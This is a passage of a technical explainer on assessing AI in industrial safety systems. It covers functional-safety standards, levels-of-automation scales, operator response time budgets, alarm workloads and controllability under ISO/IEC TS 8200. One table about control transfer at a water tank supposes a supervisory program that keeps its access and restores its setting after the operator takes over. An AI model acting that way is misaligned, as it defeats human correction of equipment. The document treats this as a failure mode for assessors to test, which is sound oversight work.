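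The owner also has to decide whether the cage is a safety function. It is one, and needs a SIL, if the plant meets its risk target only because the cage works. How often the cage has to act then matters, and Joo and Kim's trial suggests this can be often. Suppose the tank's cage receives a dangerous command every week and fails to stop one in 100. About one dangerous command then gets through every two years, which puts the float switch back at the higher demand rate in the example above. A cage used weekly also belongs in the right-hand column of the SIL table, which is for frequent demand.

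### The current standards and their replacements

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. A table in its software part lists "artificial intelligence" for fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2 to 4. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the table neither recommends the technique nor advises against it at SIL 1. A "not recommended" rating strongly discourages a technique, but developers can still use it if they provide a justification.

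Experts disagree about how much AI this entry covers. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI at all. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) interprets it as advising against AI in general from SIL 2 upwards, and reports similar restrictions in standards for railways, machinery, nuclear plants and aircraft. Braband and Schäbe read the entry more narrowly. It concerns AI that corrects faults in a control system, and the neighbouring entry concerns systems that reconfigure themselves while running. In their view, the entry doesn't cover AI that engineers designed into the system from the start, because such AI is not a reaction to a fault.

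The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it doesn't help a developer much. Under IEC 61508, safety software should also match its specification, behave predictably and be simple enough to verify. Lundteigen points out that an AI system's specification is largely implicit in its training data, so an assessor has no clear document to check the system against. An owner can still use AI in the ordinary control system, as long as the hazard analysis covers it.

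The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. DPS's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a page from Albania's standards body, shows that the final draft of the software part was registered on 1 June 2026. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a page on a standards-tracking site, voting closed on 13 November, and guidance on data-driven systems will be in a separate annex of the new edition. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The process-industry standard is changing more slowly. A list from IEC (2026) still gives the 2016 text of its main part, with a 2017 amendment.

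The third edition adopts the technology classes from TR 5469. A draft scope in *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, from the British standards body BSI, applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't extend the standard to class III software, although SILs can still apply to the hardware that runs it. The draft scope of the software part, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, mentions classes II and III but is unclear about whether they are covered. The final text may differ from both drafts. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* describes the AI change in the general part as a clarification of scope, with references to outside guidance.

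Much therefore depends on TS 22440, but ISO and IEC do not appear to have published any part of it as of early December 2026. ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a page from Serbia's standards body, shows the part with worked examples still at the committee-draft stage, with comments closed on 11 April. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, Part 1 covers the same uses as TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI, and AI as a development tool. The main change is that TS 22440 will set requirements, while TR 5469 only gives information. Until TS 22440 is published, an assessor can use the levels and classes of TR 5469 but can't certify anything against them. A usage level also doesn't settle whether an AI is a "safety component" under EU law.

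### Can anyone assure a learned component?

The simplest objection to AI in safety functions is that it makes too many mistakes. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, reports that AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, far short of the accuracy required for SILs, and gives this as a reason why railways don't use AI in such functions. The size of this gap depends on how often the AI has to decide. A model that judges one camera image a second with 99% accuracy makes 36 errors an hour. Even if only one error in a thousand is dangerous, the rate of dangerous errors is 3,600 times the highest allowed at SIL 1. A model that has to recognise one emergency every few years, and does so 99% of the time, is at the better end of the SIL 1 band. However, it would have to achieve that 99% in real emergencies, which are usually rare in the training data.

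*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that the tables in IEC 61508, which list the measures developers should use at each SIL, were written for programmed software, and that AI needs different measures. The paper suggests new tables for particular kinds of AI, but expresses doubt that anyone could show in practice that such measures achieve the failure rates required at the higher levels.

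The car industry has gone furthest in adapting its standards to AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of AI that estimates a battery's charge, uses ISO/PAS 8800, which adds AI-specific requirements to the existing safety life cycle for cars. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) found that its statistical methods largely apply to any technology, though problems such as over-fitting, where a model learns its training data too closely, need extra care. ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole car into targets for the AI component, but the paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions.

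Braband and Schäbe propose treating a learned model as a statistical one. Assessors would examine the model and its data, estimate how often it errs, and reserve part of the failure rate allowed at the relevant SIL for those errors. Getting enough evidence is difficult. If a system runs without a dangerous failure for a given number of hours, an assessor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about three divided by that number. Showing that a system meets the upper limit for SIL 4 therefore takes 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years for one installation. Braband and Schäbe give the same figure for SIL 4. For SIL 1 they give 3 million hours, but the same rule requires only 300,000, or 34 years. A hundred identical installations could accumulate 300,000 hours in about four months, but they would have to operate in similar conditions, and retraining the model could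 mean starting again.

Braband and Schäbe conclude that operating experience alone is rarely enough and that assessors have to analyse the model itself. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that the techniques in IEC 61508 don't handle "black box" software whose inner workings nobody can analyse, and that statistical evaluation of safety software remains controversial. Ladkin also argues that TR 5469 describes AI as a store of knowledge that ordinary software consults, which doesn't fit adaptive controllers such as the neural network that helped to adjust the flight controls of a NASA research aircraft. The passage Ladkin quotes differs from the text published in India, so part of this criticism may concern an earlier draft. Either way, a controller that keeps learning in flight falls outside the table at levels A to C.

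Lundteigen recalls similar doubts when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. Many specialists opposed using them for safety in place of hardwired relays, arguing that software was hard to understand and easy to change, and that its faults could stay hidden for years. The first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998, and programmable safety systems are now routine. This precedent suggests that assurance methods can catch up with a technology. However, engineers could write down what those programs were supposed to do and check the code line by line, and they still need a substitute for that check when the system is a neural network.

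## Grading who decides

An AI system that can move equipment may still leave part of the decision to a person. Engineers have graded this division of work since the 1970s, and reactors, aircraft, trains and cars now each have their own scales. All of these scales can be applied to, for example, an AI that monitors a utility's high-voltage lines. When a line nears its limit, the AI works out which circuit breakers to open and close to reroute the power. It shows the plan to an operator and starts a two-minute countdown. If nobody presses "stop", it sends the commands.

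### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale has ten levels. Sheridan and Verplank set it out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
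| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

This is the shortened list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) published. The 1978 wording of level 6 was stricter because it required the computer to inform the person in plenty of time to stop the action. The line-switching AI is at level 6 on the shortened list, but under the 1978 wording it belongs there only if two minutes gives the person plenty of time to stop the switching.

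At Level 5, management by consent, the machine acts only after a person approves. At Level 6, management by exception, it acts unless a person stops it.

A single scale of automation levels can't describe a system that analyses data automatically but leaves the action to a person, as Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors*. Parasuraman and colleagues addressed this by dividing the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic.

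The line-switching AI gathers and analyses readings by itself, then chooses a plan and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it. A rival product might gather and analyse readings in the same way but only advise the operator, who would work the breakers.

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden research project on nuclear control rooms, discusses alarm filters among other uses of AI. An alarm filter automates only the earlier functions and leaves choosing and acting to the operators.

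### The scales in use

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two scales. Dennis (2023), in *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration*, presents the one for AI, which the agency calls "notional":

- **Level 0:** the plant uses no AI.
- **Level 1:** AI helps with work that doesn't affect the plant's safety, security or control.
- **Level 2:** AI makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets these and carries them out.
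- **Level 3:** AI decides and acts under human oversight.
- **Level 4:** AI runs the process without relying on a person at all.

Dennis distinguishes autonomy from automation by whether a system can respond to situations nobody programmed it to handle. A reactor protection system that acts when a reading crosses a fixed limit is automated but not autonomous.

The NRC's other scale is in NUREG-0700, its guidance on control-room design. The scale covers any kind of automation and has five levels: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation. Choi and Kim call the third revision of NUREG-0700 the NRC's current reference for describing automated functions.

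The AI scale is still only a framework for discussion. On a web page updated in November 2026, the NRC says its existing rules are generally sufficient for AI and doesn't mention the levels. An NRC working group has discussed nine options for AI guidance.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by authority, meaning the ability of the person or the AI to make decisions without the other's approval. At level 1A the AI helps a person gather or analyse information, and at 1B it helps them decide. At level 2 it can decide and act, but the person can intervene in every action. The person keeps full authority at 2A and gives up part of it at 2B. At 3A the person can override the AI only when an alert shows that safety or security requires it, and at 3B no person is involved. An applicant who is unsure of the level should assume the higher one.

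These definitions come from Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper (March 2024), which gives detailed guidance only for levels 1 and 2. EASA's (2026) summary for a September conference of aviation authorities also lists a level 0, for AI that processes information with no direct user and no link to decisions. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 03 that extends the guidance to level 3, with comments due by 12 August. Binding rules will take longer. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second proposal will link them to existing aviation rules.

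The rail grades in IEC 62290, a standard for metros and similar urban lines, depend on which tasks staff on the train still perform. At grade 0, the driver runs the train on sight. At grade 1, the driver still drives, but a protection system enforces the limits. At grade 2, the system accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the track. A grade 3 train has an attendant but no driver at the front. A grade 4 train can run with no staff on board, though people in a control centre may still be watching it.

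SAE J3016, from the engineering society SAE International, grades road vehicles from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the driver has to watch the road, even if the car steers and brakes. At level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, within the conditions it was built for, and level 5 removes the limit on conditions. Choi and Kim describe the shift of responsibility for this fallback from person to system as an influential "tipping point".

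ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terms, has a scale like the one in TR 5469, and its top level is "autonomy" in the same strict sense. It lists partial, conditional, high and full automation between assistance and autonomy. Conditional automation requires someone outside the system to be ready to take over.

The edition matters when a contract cites one of these scales. The descriptions above follow the 2014 edition of IEC 62290-1, the 2021 revision of SAE J3016 and the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989.

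### One system on every scale

| Scale | What separates the levels | Score for the line-switching AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | Who chooses, who acts and what the person is told | 6 |
| Four functions | How automatic each function is | Gathering and analysing are automatic; choosing and acting are automatic subject to a veto |
| NRC scale for AI, 0 to 4 | Whether a person or the AI makes decisions that could affect the plant | 3 |
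| NRC control-room scale, 1 to 5 | Whether the machine needs approval | 4, operation by exception, but the definitions differ |
| EASA, 0 to 3B | How much authority the person keeps | 2B if the operator follows every plan; 3A if they step in only on alerts |
| IEC 62290, 0 to 4 | Which tasks staff on the train perform | None; 4 by analogy, if nobody works at the substation |
| SAE J3016, 0 to 5 | Who drives, who watches and who takes over | None; 2, 3 or 4 by analogy |
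| ISO/IEC 22989, seven categories | How far the system depends on outside control | Conditional automation if the operator has to be ready to take over; otherwise high or full |

The rail and road scores are only analogies, since neither standard covers power lines. The rail analogy is weaker. A substation can have no staff on site even when an operator switches its breakers remotely by hand, so the rail grade is little help in determining who decides.

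The road analogy is more useful because it shows what the description leaves out. The AI would resemble a level 2 car if the operator had to watch for its mistakes, a level 3 car if it asked the operator to take over when it couldn't continue, and a level 4 car if it could put the network in a safe state by itself. The two-minute countdown doesn't show which of these applies, so the assessor has to find out what happens when the AI fails halfway through a switching sequence.

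EASA's boundary depends on the operator's working habits. The line-switching AI can act without anyone's approval, which is authority in EASA's sense, and the rule for doubtful cases also favours the higher level. A supplier might still argue for a level as low as 2A, since one of EASA's examples of 2A is an automatic landing that the pilot can abandon.

"Exception" has two meanings. Choi and Kim use it for a system that announces an action and carries it out unless the operator rejects it within a set time, as in the example. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) has a five-level scale for nuclear plants, in which the term means that the automation handles everything until specific circumstances arise, and operators must then approve the critical decisions. Suppose the utility's plan would cut off a hospital. If the operator doesn't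 respond, the plan goes ahead under the first definition but could be blocked under the second. A contract for "operation by exception" should therefore state what happens when the operator doesn't respond.

The scales also differ on consent. Suppose the utility removes the countdown, so that the AI works the breakers only after the operator presses "approve". The output is then advice, as it was with the "approve" button at the water tank. However, EASA's level 2A includes systems that automatically carry out a decision the user has made. The new version falls between levels 2 and 3 on the NRC's scale for AI, because at level 2 a person both vets the recommendation and carries it out, while at level 3 the algorithm makes the decision.

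Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, treat the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop as the crucial distinction for infrastructure. A human in the loop must approve the decision, while a human on the loop supervises a system that runs by itself and can override it. They recommend approval in advance for restoring service and reconfiguring networks, where mistakes can do major harm. On that advice, the utility should replace its countdown with an approval step. But they accept full automation for balancing loads within milliseconds, because people are too slow to do it.

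### When the operator is busy or away

An attentive operator with plenty of time can get the same result under consent, by approving good plans, as under exception, by stopping bad ones. But if the operator doesn't respond, the plan goes ahead only under exception.

Suppose a storm leads the system to propose three plans at once, and each takes the operator 90 seconds to check. Under exception, the operator has time to check only the first. The other two go ahead at two minutes unless the operator stops them without a full check. Under consent, the operator can check all three, but does not decide on the last until four and a half minutes have passed. By then an overloaded line may have tripped, pushing its power onto neighbouring lines.

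The trade-off is easier to calculate when the operator is away. Suppose the AI proposes 200 plans a year, 2% of them are harmful, and the operator is away for one plan in ten. On average, those 20 plans include 19.6 sound ones and 0.4 harmful ones. Under consent, the utility carries out none of them and loses the benefit of the 19.6. Under exception, it carries out all 20, including one harmful plan every two and a half years. Exception is therefore better as long as the loss from a harmful plan is less than 49 times the loss from missing a sound one.

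That figure holds only if the AI is equally reliable whether or not anyone is available. In a storm the operator is busier and the network is in an unusual state, so the AI may make more mistakes when nobody has time to catch them. If one plan in five were harmful under those conditions, the threshold would drop from 49 to 4.

Consent doesn't guarantee a good decision even when the person is there. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction included incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed these conflicts and so failed to block the machine's action, especially when they were under time pressure or when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction.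 At the utility, an operator may similarly agree with the aim of relieving a line without noticing that the sequence of breaker movements is wrong.

Exception also makes it hard to choose when to step in, as Dekker and Woods describe in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. They gave controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of a proposed air traffic system, in which aircraft would choose more of their own paths and controllers would step in only when needed, and took them through a series of imagined incidents. Stepping in early was hard to justify, because it reduced the traffic the airspace could handle, and hard to do given the controllers' workload. Stepping in late was just as difficult. An operator watching a switching plan has the same problem. After 20 seconds there is little evidence against the plan, but by 1:50 a line is overloaded and almost two minutes have been lost.

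The utility could start the countdown only after the operator acknowledges the plan. If nobody were at the desk to acknowledge it, the plan would not go ahead, as under consent. It would also share consent's drawback, since sound plans would have to wait until somebody returned.

### The case against levels

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It thought the levels focused attention on the machine rather than on how people and machines work together. A single mission also involves many functions, which can be at different levels at once, and those levels can change during the mission. The board wanted designers to assign each mental task explicitly to a person or a computer, and to let the assignment vary by phase of the mission and by rank in the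 organisation.

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw and colleagues object that autonomy isn't one quantity. They separate self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. Suppose the line-switching AI learned only from summer data. In January it would be as free to act as in summer but less able to act well, and its level on most of the scales above would stay the same.

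Defenders of levels can cite experiments showing that how people and machines divide the work has measurable effects. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people performed a simulated control task with different divisions of work. Automating the execution of actions helped most in normal operation, but it left people worse at recovering when the automation failed. The effect therefore depended on which function the designers automated and on whether the automation was working, which is close to the critics' point.

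Kaber reviewed the dispute in 2018 and conceded weaknesses in the assumptions behind the scales, but saw the scales as a basis for better models. The replies were divided. Endsley defended the level of automation as a central choice in design. Miller argued that even a good set of discrete steps loses information. Jamieson and Skraaning went furthest and suggested that researchers consider abandoning levels, partly because the expected trade-offs hadn't appeared in their studies with realistic nuclear control-room simulators.

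Kaber and the critics disagree mainly about whether levels help designers and predict how people will perform. An assessor can use levels before researchers settle this, because an assessor needs a description of who does what. Levels describe that well enough as long as the assessor doesn't have to give the whole system a single number.

### A grade for each function in each mode

The usable rule is to grade each of the four functions separately in every mode in which the equipment runs. Four grades are enough: a person does it, the machine does it after approval, the machine does it unless stopped, or the machine does it alone. For the line-switching AI, the record might look like this:

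| Function | Normal day, operator at the desk | Storm, several plans at once | Night, desk empty | AI switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering readings | Machine alone | Machine alone | Machine alone | Machine alone, through the ordinary sensors |
| Analysing them | Machine alone | Machine alone | Machine alone | Person |
| Choosing a plan | Machine unless stopped | Machine alone for plans nobody has time to check | Machine alone | Person |
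| Working the breakers | Machine unless stopped | Machine alone for plans nobody has time to check | Machine alone | Person, by remote control |
| Category | Supervised automation, if two minutes is enough | Autonomous control for the unchecked plans | Autonomous control | No AI output |

The grade for the last function determines the category, because that function moves the equipment. The other grades show what an operator would need to object. An operator who gets both the readings and the analysis from the AI has little independent evidence against its plan.

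Emergencies need their own columns because they may call for either more or less automation than routine work. Choi and Kim suggest more automation for routine nuclear procedures, where operators' attention fades over long hours, and less for emergency procedures, where operators should keep their authority. This is feasible for the small reactors they consider. One design is approved for three operators to run up to twelve reactors, but its passive safety systems keep a reactor safe without operator action. On a power grid, there may be only seconds to respond. O'Hara and colleagues accept that automation should start some critical actions, such as shutting down a reactor, because people can't perform them reliably in the time available.

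A regulator or insurer may still want one grade for the whole system. The safest choice is to grade it by the mode with the least human control. EASA similarly sets an AI's level at the highest its full capability reaches. The grade should accompany the table, because a single grade doesn't show how often each mode occurs.

The record should also show who or what changes the mode. In an example from O'Hara and colleagues, a computerised procedure normally runs a sequence of steps with the operators' consent, but operators can control each step themselves. At the utility, an operator who leaves the desk for coffee changes the mode from supervised automation to autonomous control, perhaps without realising it.

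## Testing whether a person can stop it in time

An operator who has the authority and a button to override an AI system can still act too late. The staff at Buncefield had two and a half hours to act but didn't know anything was wrong. The assessor therefore has to time the whole intervention, from the fault to the moment the equipment is safe.

### A budget in minutes

The time available is the process safety time, the time between a dangerous fault and the harm it causes if nothing is done. Within that time, the fault must be detected and diagnosed, a person must decide what to do and act, and the equipment must respond.

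Suppose the water tank's AI sets a target of 6 metres on a night when the town draws only 50 cubic metres an hour. With the valve fully open, the level rises 3 metres an hour. An alarm sounds at 4 metres, and the water reaches the rim 20 minutes later.

| Stage | What happens | Usual case | Slow diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The operator hears the alarm and looks at the level | 2 min | 2 min |
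| Diagnosis | The operator works out whether the gauge, the valve or the AI's target is wrong | 8 min | 15 min |
| Decision and action | The operator decides to overrule the AI, switches to manual and orders the valve shut | 3 min | 3 min |
| Equipment response | The valve closes | 4 min | 4 min |
| Total | | 17 min | 24 min |

The usual case leaves three minutes to spare. In the slow case, the valve only starts to close as the water reaches the rim. Counting the full closing time is slightly cautious, because the level stops rising a little before the valve is completely shut.

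Diagnosis is the stage most likely to overrun when an AI sets the targets. An operator can easily see that a target water level of 6 metres is wrong for a 5-metre tank, but a target of 4.4 metres is harder to judge because the operator has to find out whether the AI has a good reason to store extra water.

After the Buncefield explosion, the Process Safety Leadership Group, made up of British regulators and companies, examined how operators respond to alarms. Its *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* warns that review teams tend to find the right response obvious and so allow too little time for it. It asks them to consider new staff, and experienced staff who have never met that alarm. It also advises caution where the operator may need to consult a supervisor first. An assessor should therefore time the least experienced person who works the shift alone.

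### Where the clock starts and stops

IEC 61511 measures process safety time from the failure. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) quotes that definition but calculates the time from the alarm, dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by the speed at which the measurement is changing. If the tank's fault occurs with the water at 3 metres, the process safety time is 40 minutes from the failure but only 20 from the alarm. An owner who compares the operator's 17 minutes with the 40 is including 20 minutes before the operator had an alarm to respond to.

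The term "alarm response time" is easy to misread. EEMUA's *Alarm Response Time*, a definition from a British association of equipment users, defines it as the delay between the process becoming abnormal and the alarm starting. It doesn't include anything the operator does.

The result also depends on whether the period ends when the safety system trips or when harm occurs. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade journal PTQ, divides process safety time into the time before the safety system trips and the time available for it to work after that. At the tank, the water reaches the float switch, at 4.5 metres, 10 minutes after the alarm. An operator who orders the valve shut after 13 minutes could still prevent a flood if the float switch failed, so a person can stop the AI before harm occurs. But that operator is too late to keep the float switch from being needed. Moving the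 alarm down to 3.5 metres would give the operator 20 minutes before the switch trips, but it would also cause more alarms on nights when the AI has good reason to fill the tank high.

Akintoye and Harrow checked their calculations with a simulation of a distillation column at a planned chemical plant. In one scenario they shut off a refrigerant supply and watched a compressor's temperature climb from its alarm setting of 80°C towards its limit of 120°C. They also simulated rising pressure and a falling liquid level. All three scenarios gave an operator far less than the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommended for a response, so they concluded that the alarms couldn't serve as effective safety layers.

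### What an operator's response is worth

That guidance was the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, a widely used guide to alarm systems. The American standard is ISA-18.2, and the international one is IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that both standards are aligned with EEMUA 191, which had just come out in a new edition. IEC 62682 describes the operator's work as detecting, diagnosing and responding. An operator who overrules an AI does the same work, so these documents are a reasonable starting point even though they were written for alarms.

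Safety engineers usually count an operator's response to an alarm as reducing risk by a factor of ten at most, which assumes that it fails at least one time in ten. The Process Safety Leadership Group sets this limit for any alarm that doesn't meet the requirements of IEC 61511. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for British safety inspectors, requires an owner who claims more than a tenfold reduction to treat the alarm, the operator and the valve together as a safety system under IEC 61511. The leadership group also agrees with EEMUA 191 that no one can claim SIL 2 or higher for a function that includes an operator's response.

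Company practice has been less uniform. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) describes companies that gave alarms no credit and others that allowed a hundredfold reduction in risk. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper by the safety consultancy exida, reproduces a table that accepts a 99% success rate, but only for a few responses that staff have drilled until they are automatic. According to the table, plants rarely achieve this. For ordinary responses, the accepted rate is 90%, provided that the operator has clear indications, training and more than 20 minutes to respond, and that someone is always watching. If any of these conditions is missing, the rate is zero.

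An owner should claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a person's ability to overrule an AI. Drills make a response automatic when the fault is always the same, but an AI can go wrong in ways that nobody has rehearsed.

The credit given to the operator makes a large difference at the tank. With the optimising AI installed, the water reached the float switch once in two years and the tank overflowed once in 200 years. An operator who stops nine in ten of those rises would cut overflows to once in 2,000 years. If the operator fails one time in five, the rate exida uses in a worked example, the tank would overflow once in 1,000 years, the same as before the company installed the AI. If the operator has too little time to act, the rate stays at once in 200 years.

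Sources disagree about how much time is enough. In a 2017 conference paper, *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, the process-safety consultant Bridges accepts much shorter times than EEMUA 191 did in 2007, but adds that the operator's part should take no more than half the process safety time.

| Source | Time for the operator's response |
|---|---|
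| EEMUA 191 (2007), as Akintoye and Harrow report it | At least 20 to 30 minutes |
| The table in exida's paper | More than 20 minutes |
| One company that exida mentions | No credit if the process safety time is under 10 minutes |
| Bridges | Over 10 minutes if staff must go into the plant, over 5 if they can act from the control room |
| Worked example from the Process Safety Leadership Group | 5 minutes, including the time for the flow to stop |

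Much of the spread comes from how much thinking the response requires. In the leadership group's example, a fuel tank is filling at 1,200 cubic metres an hour, which raises the level 0.2 metres in five minutes. The alarm is therefore set 0.2 metres below the trip, giving the operator five minutes to stop the transfer. Someone who must first work out whether an AI is right needs a time closer to the longer figures.

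The water company can shorten the job with a standing rule that operators switch to manual when the level passes 4 metres and investigate afterwards. Postponing the eight-minute diagnosis cuts the total to nine minutes. The operator's part falls from 13 minutes to 5, which satisfies Bridges's limit of half the process safety time, or 10 minutes. The drawback is that operators will sometimes switch off an AI that was right.

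Besides enough time, the leadership group expects written instructions, regular practice, a clear high-priority alarm and an operator who is always present. The alarm's sensor and the operator's means of acting must be independent of whatever caused the problem. If the tank's AI and its alarm share a gauge and the gauge sticks, the operator gets no credit as a safeguard against that fault, even with half an hour to spare.

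Bridges applies the same principle to people. If an operator's mistake started the event, an analyst can't assume that the same operator will correct it, because the tiredness or overload that caused the mistake may still be there. So an operator who approved a bad AI plan shouldn't count as the safeguard against it.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

Operators in the same control room can supervise some equipment effectively but not the rest. Grid frequency is the clearest case of something that changes too fast for them. Suppose a 50-hertz grid suddenly loses 5% of its generation, and its spinning machines store enough energy to supply the full load for four seconds. The frequency starts to fall at 0.05 × 50 / (2 × 4), or about 0.3 hertz a second. Without any response, it would drop by one hertz in roughly three seconds, before an operator could finish reading the alarm. An AI that controls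 a battery's reaction to such a drop is therefore in autonomous control during those seconds, however many people are in the room. Operators can set its limits beforehand and disconnect it afterwards.

Overloaded power lines heat up slowly, so operators often have minutes to act. The line-switching AI gives them two minutes to veto a plan, and each plan takes 90 seconds to check. That leaves 30 seconds to notice the plan, decide and press "stop", which is enough for someone already looking at the right screen but not for someone on the phone. If the veto comes too late, the operator may still have time to reverse the switching before a line trips. The assessor should time this reversal separately, because reversing a sequence of breaker movements takes longer than pressing a button.

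A large reservoir may take hours to overflow. With a surface of 20,000 square metres and 1,000 cubic metres an hour more flowing in than out, the level rises 5 centimetres an hour. If the water starts half a metre below the top, the operators have ten hours to stop it. A technician who lives an hour away can easily do so, although the same arrangement left the town's small tank under autonomous control. The risk is that nobody notices such a slow change. If staff check the level only every eight hours, most of the ten hours may be gone before they respond.

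Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the main car-safety standard defines controllability by the driver's "timely reactions", so the definition can't be applied directly to cars that don't need an attentive driver. They propose also counting the vehicle's own ability to fall back to a safe state. An assessor of infrastructure can give credit for such a fallback, but should record it as automatic protection because it doesn't show whether a person can intervene.

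### How many recommendations one person can check

An operator who can check one recommendation in time may not be able to keep up when many arrive each hour. If each check takes 90 seconds, one person can check at most 40 recommendations an hour. Checking 30 takes 45 minutes, but if 60 arrive every hour, the backlog grows by at least 20 an hour.

Even 30 an hour is too many if the checks are urgent, because recommendations don't arrive evenly spaced. If they arrive at random, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 135 seconds before the operator can start on a new one, which is longer than the line-switching AI's countdown. At 12 an hour, the average wait is 19 seconds.

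According to Emerson, a maker of control systems, the alarm standards EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 also give 12 an hour, averaged over a long period, as the most new alarms that one operator can manage. The ISA-18.2 table in exida's paper lists about six an hour as very likely to be acceptable. An owner who plans on 30 careful checks of AI recommendations an hour is asking for two and a half times the maximum for alarms, and the operator has to deal with the alarms as well. Alarms and recommendations aren't equivalent, though, and some recommendations take only seconds to check.

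Averages also understate the workload in the worst hours. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. Checking them at 90 seconds each would take almost seven hours. The assessor should count the recommendations in the busiest hour on record, preferably during a storm or an equipment failure, and multiply that count by the time a check takes, as measured on shift. Hiring a second person halves each person's load only if the two can divide the work without consulting each other.

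### Taking control and giving it back

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also known as TS 8200, sets two conditions for controllability. The system must show a controller enough about its state to allow control, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A system with a frozen display fails the first condition, and one whose stop button relies on a broken network link fails the second. TS 8200 describes a system that can't receive or execute feasible instructions as being in an "out of control state", and lists interrupted communication among the causes. The assessor can test for this by disconnecting the link and pressing "stop".

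A *control point* is any part of the system's interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch. *Engagement* means that a controller takes over a set of control points, and *disengagement* means that a controller releases them. A *transfer* of control consists of both.

Suppose a supervisory program normally has control of the tank's target level setting and the switch between automatic and manual. When the alarm sounds, the operator takes over both.

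| Step | What it costs at the tank | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement by the operator | Time to log in and read the level, the flows and the valve's position | The operator assumes the takeover worked, but the system never confirmed it |
| Disengagement by the program | The savings from filling the tank when electricity is cheap | The program keeps its access and restores the 6-metre target a minute later |
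| Transfer as a whole | The minutes until the operator alone is in charge | The program lets go too early, and nobody is in charge |

TS 8200 defines the cost of control broadly, to include time, energy, materials and side effects on the surroundings. It treats the cost of a transfer separately because handing over the control points doesn't in itself change anything. When the operator takes charge of the tank, for example, the valve is still open. If the transfer takes four minutes that nobody counted, the total rises from 17 minutes to 21 and exceeds the limit.

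Meeting TS 8200 does not ensure that a person can stop the system, because the controller can be a human or "another external agent". A system could satisfy both conditions even if only another program could stop it. A supplier who cites TS 8200 should therefore say who or what the controller is.

### When stopping is the hazard

Stopping is safe for many machines, but some equipment needs continuous control. PTQ describes a refinery project where a loss of steam could set off a cascade of safety shutdowns. If an AI ran the steam supply there and its stop button closed the valves, pressing the button could cause more trouble than the original fault.

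A sequence of actions can also be dangerous to interrupt. Suppose the line-switching AI moves a hospital from one power line to another by opening the first line's breaker and then closing the second's. If an operator stops it between the two steps, the hospital is left without power from either line. Reversing the order keeps the hospital supplied, but a stop between the steps then leaves the two lines connected, which may overload one of them.

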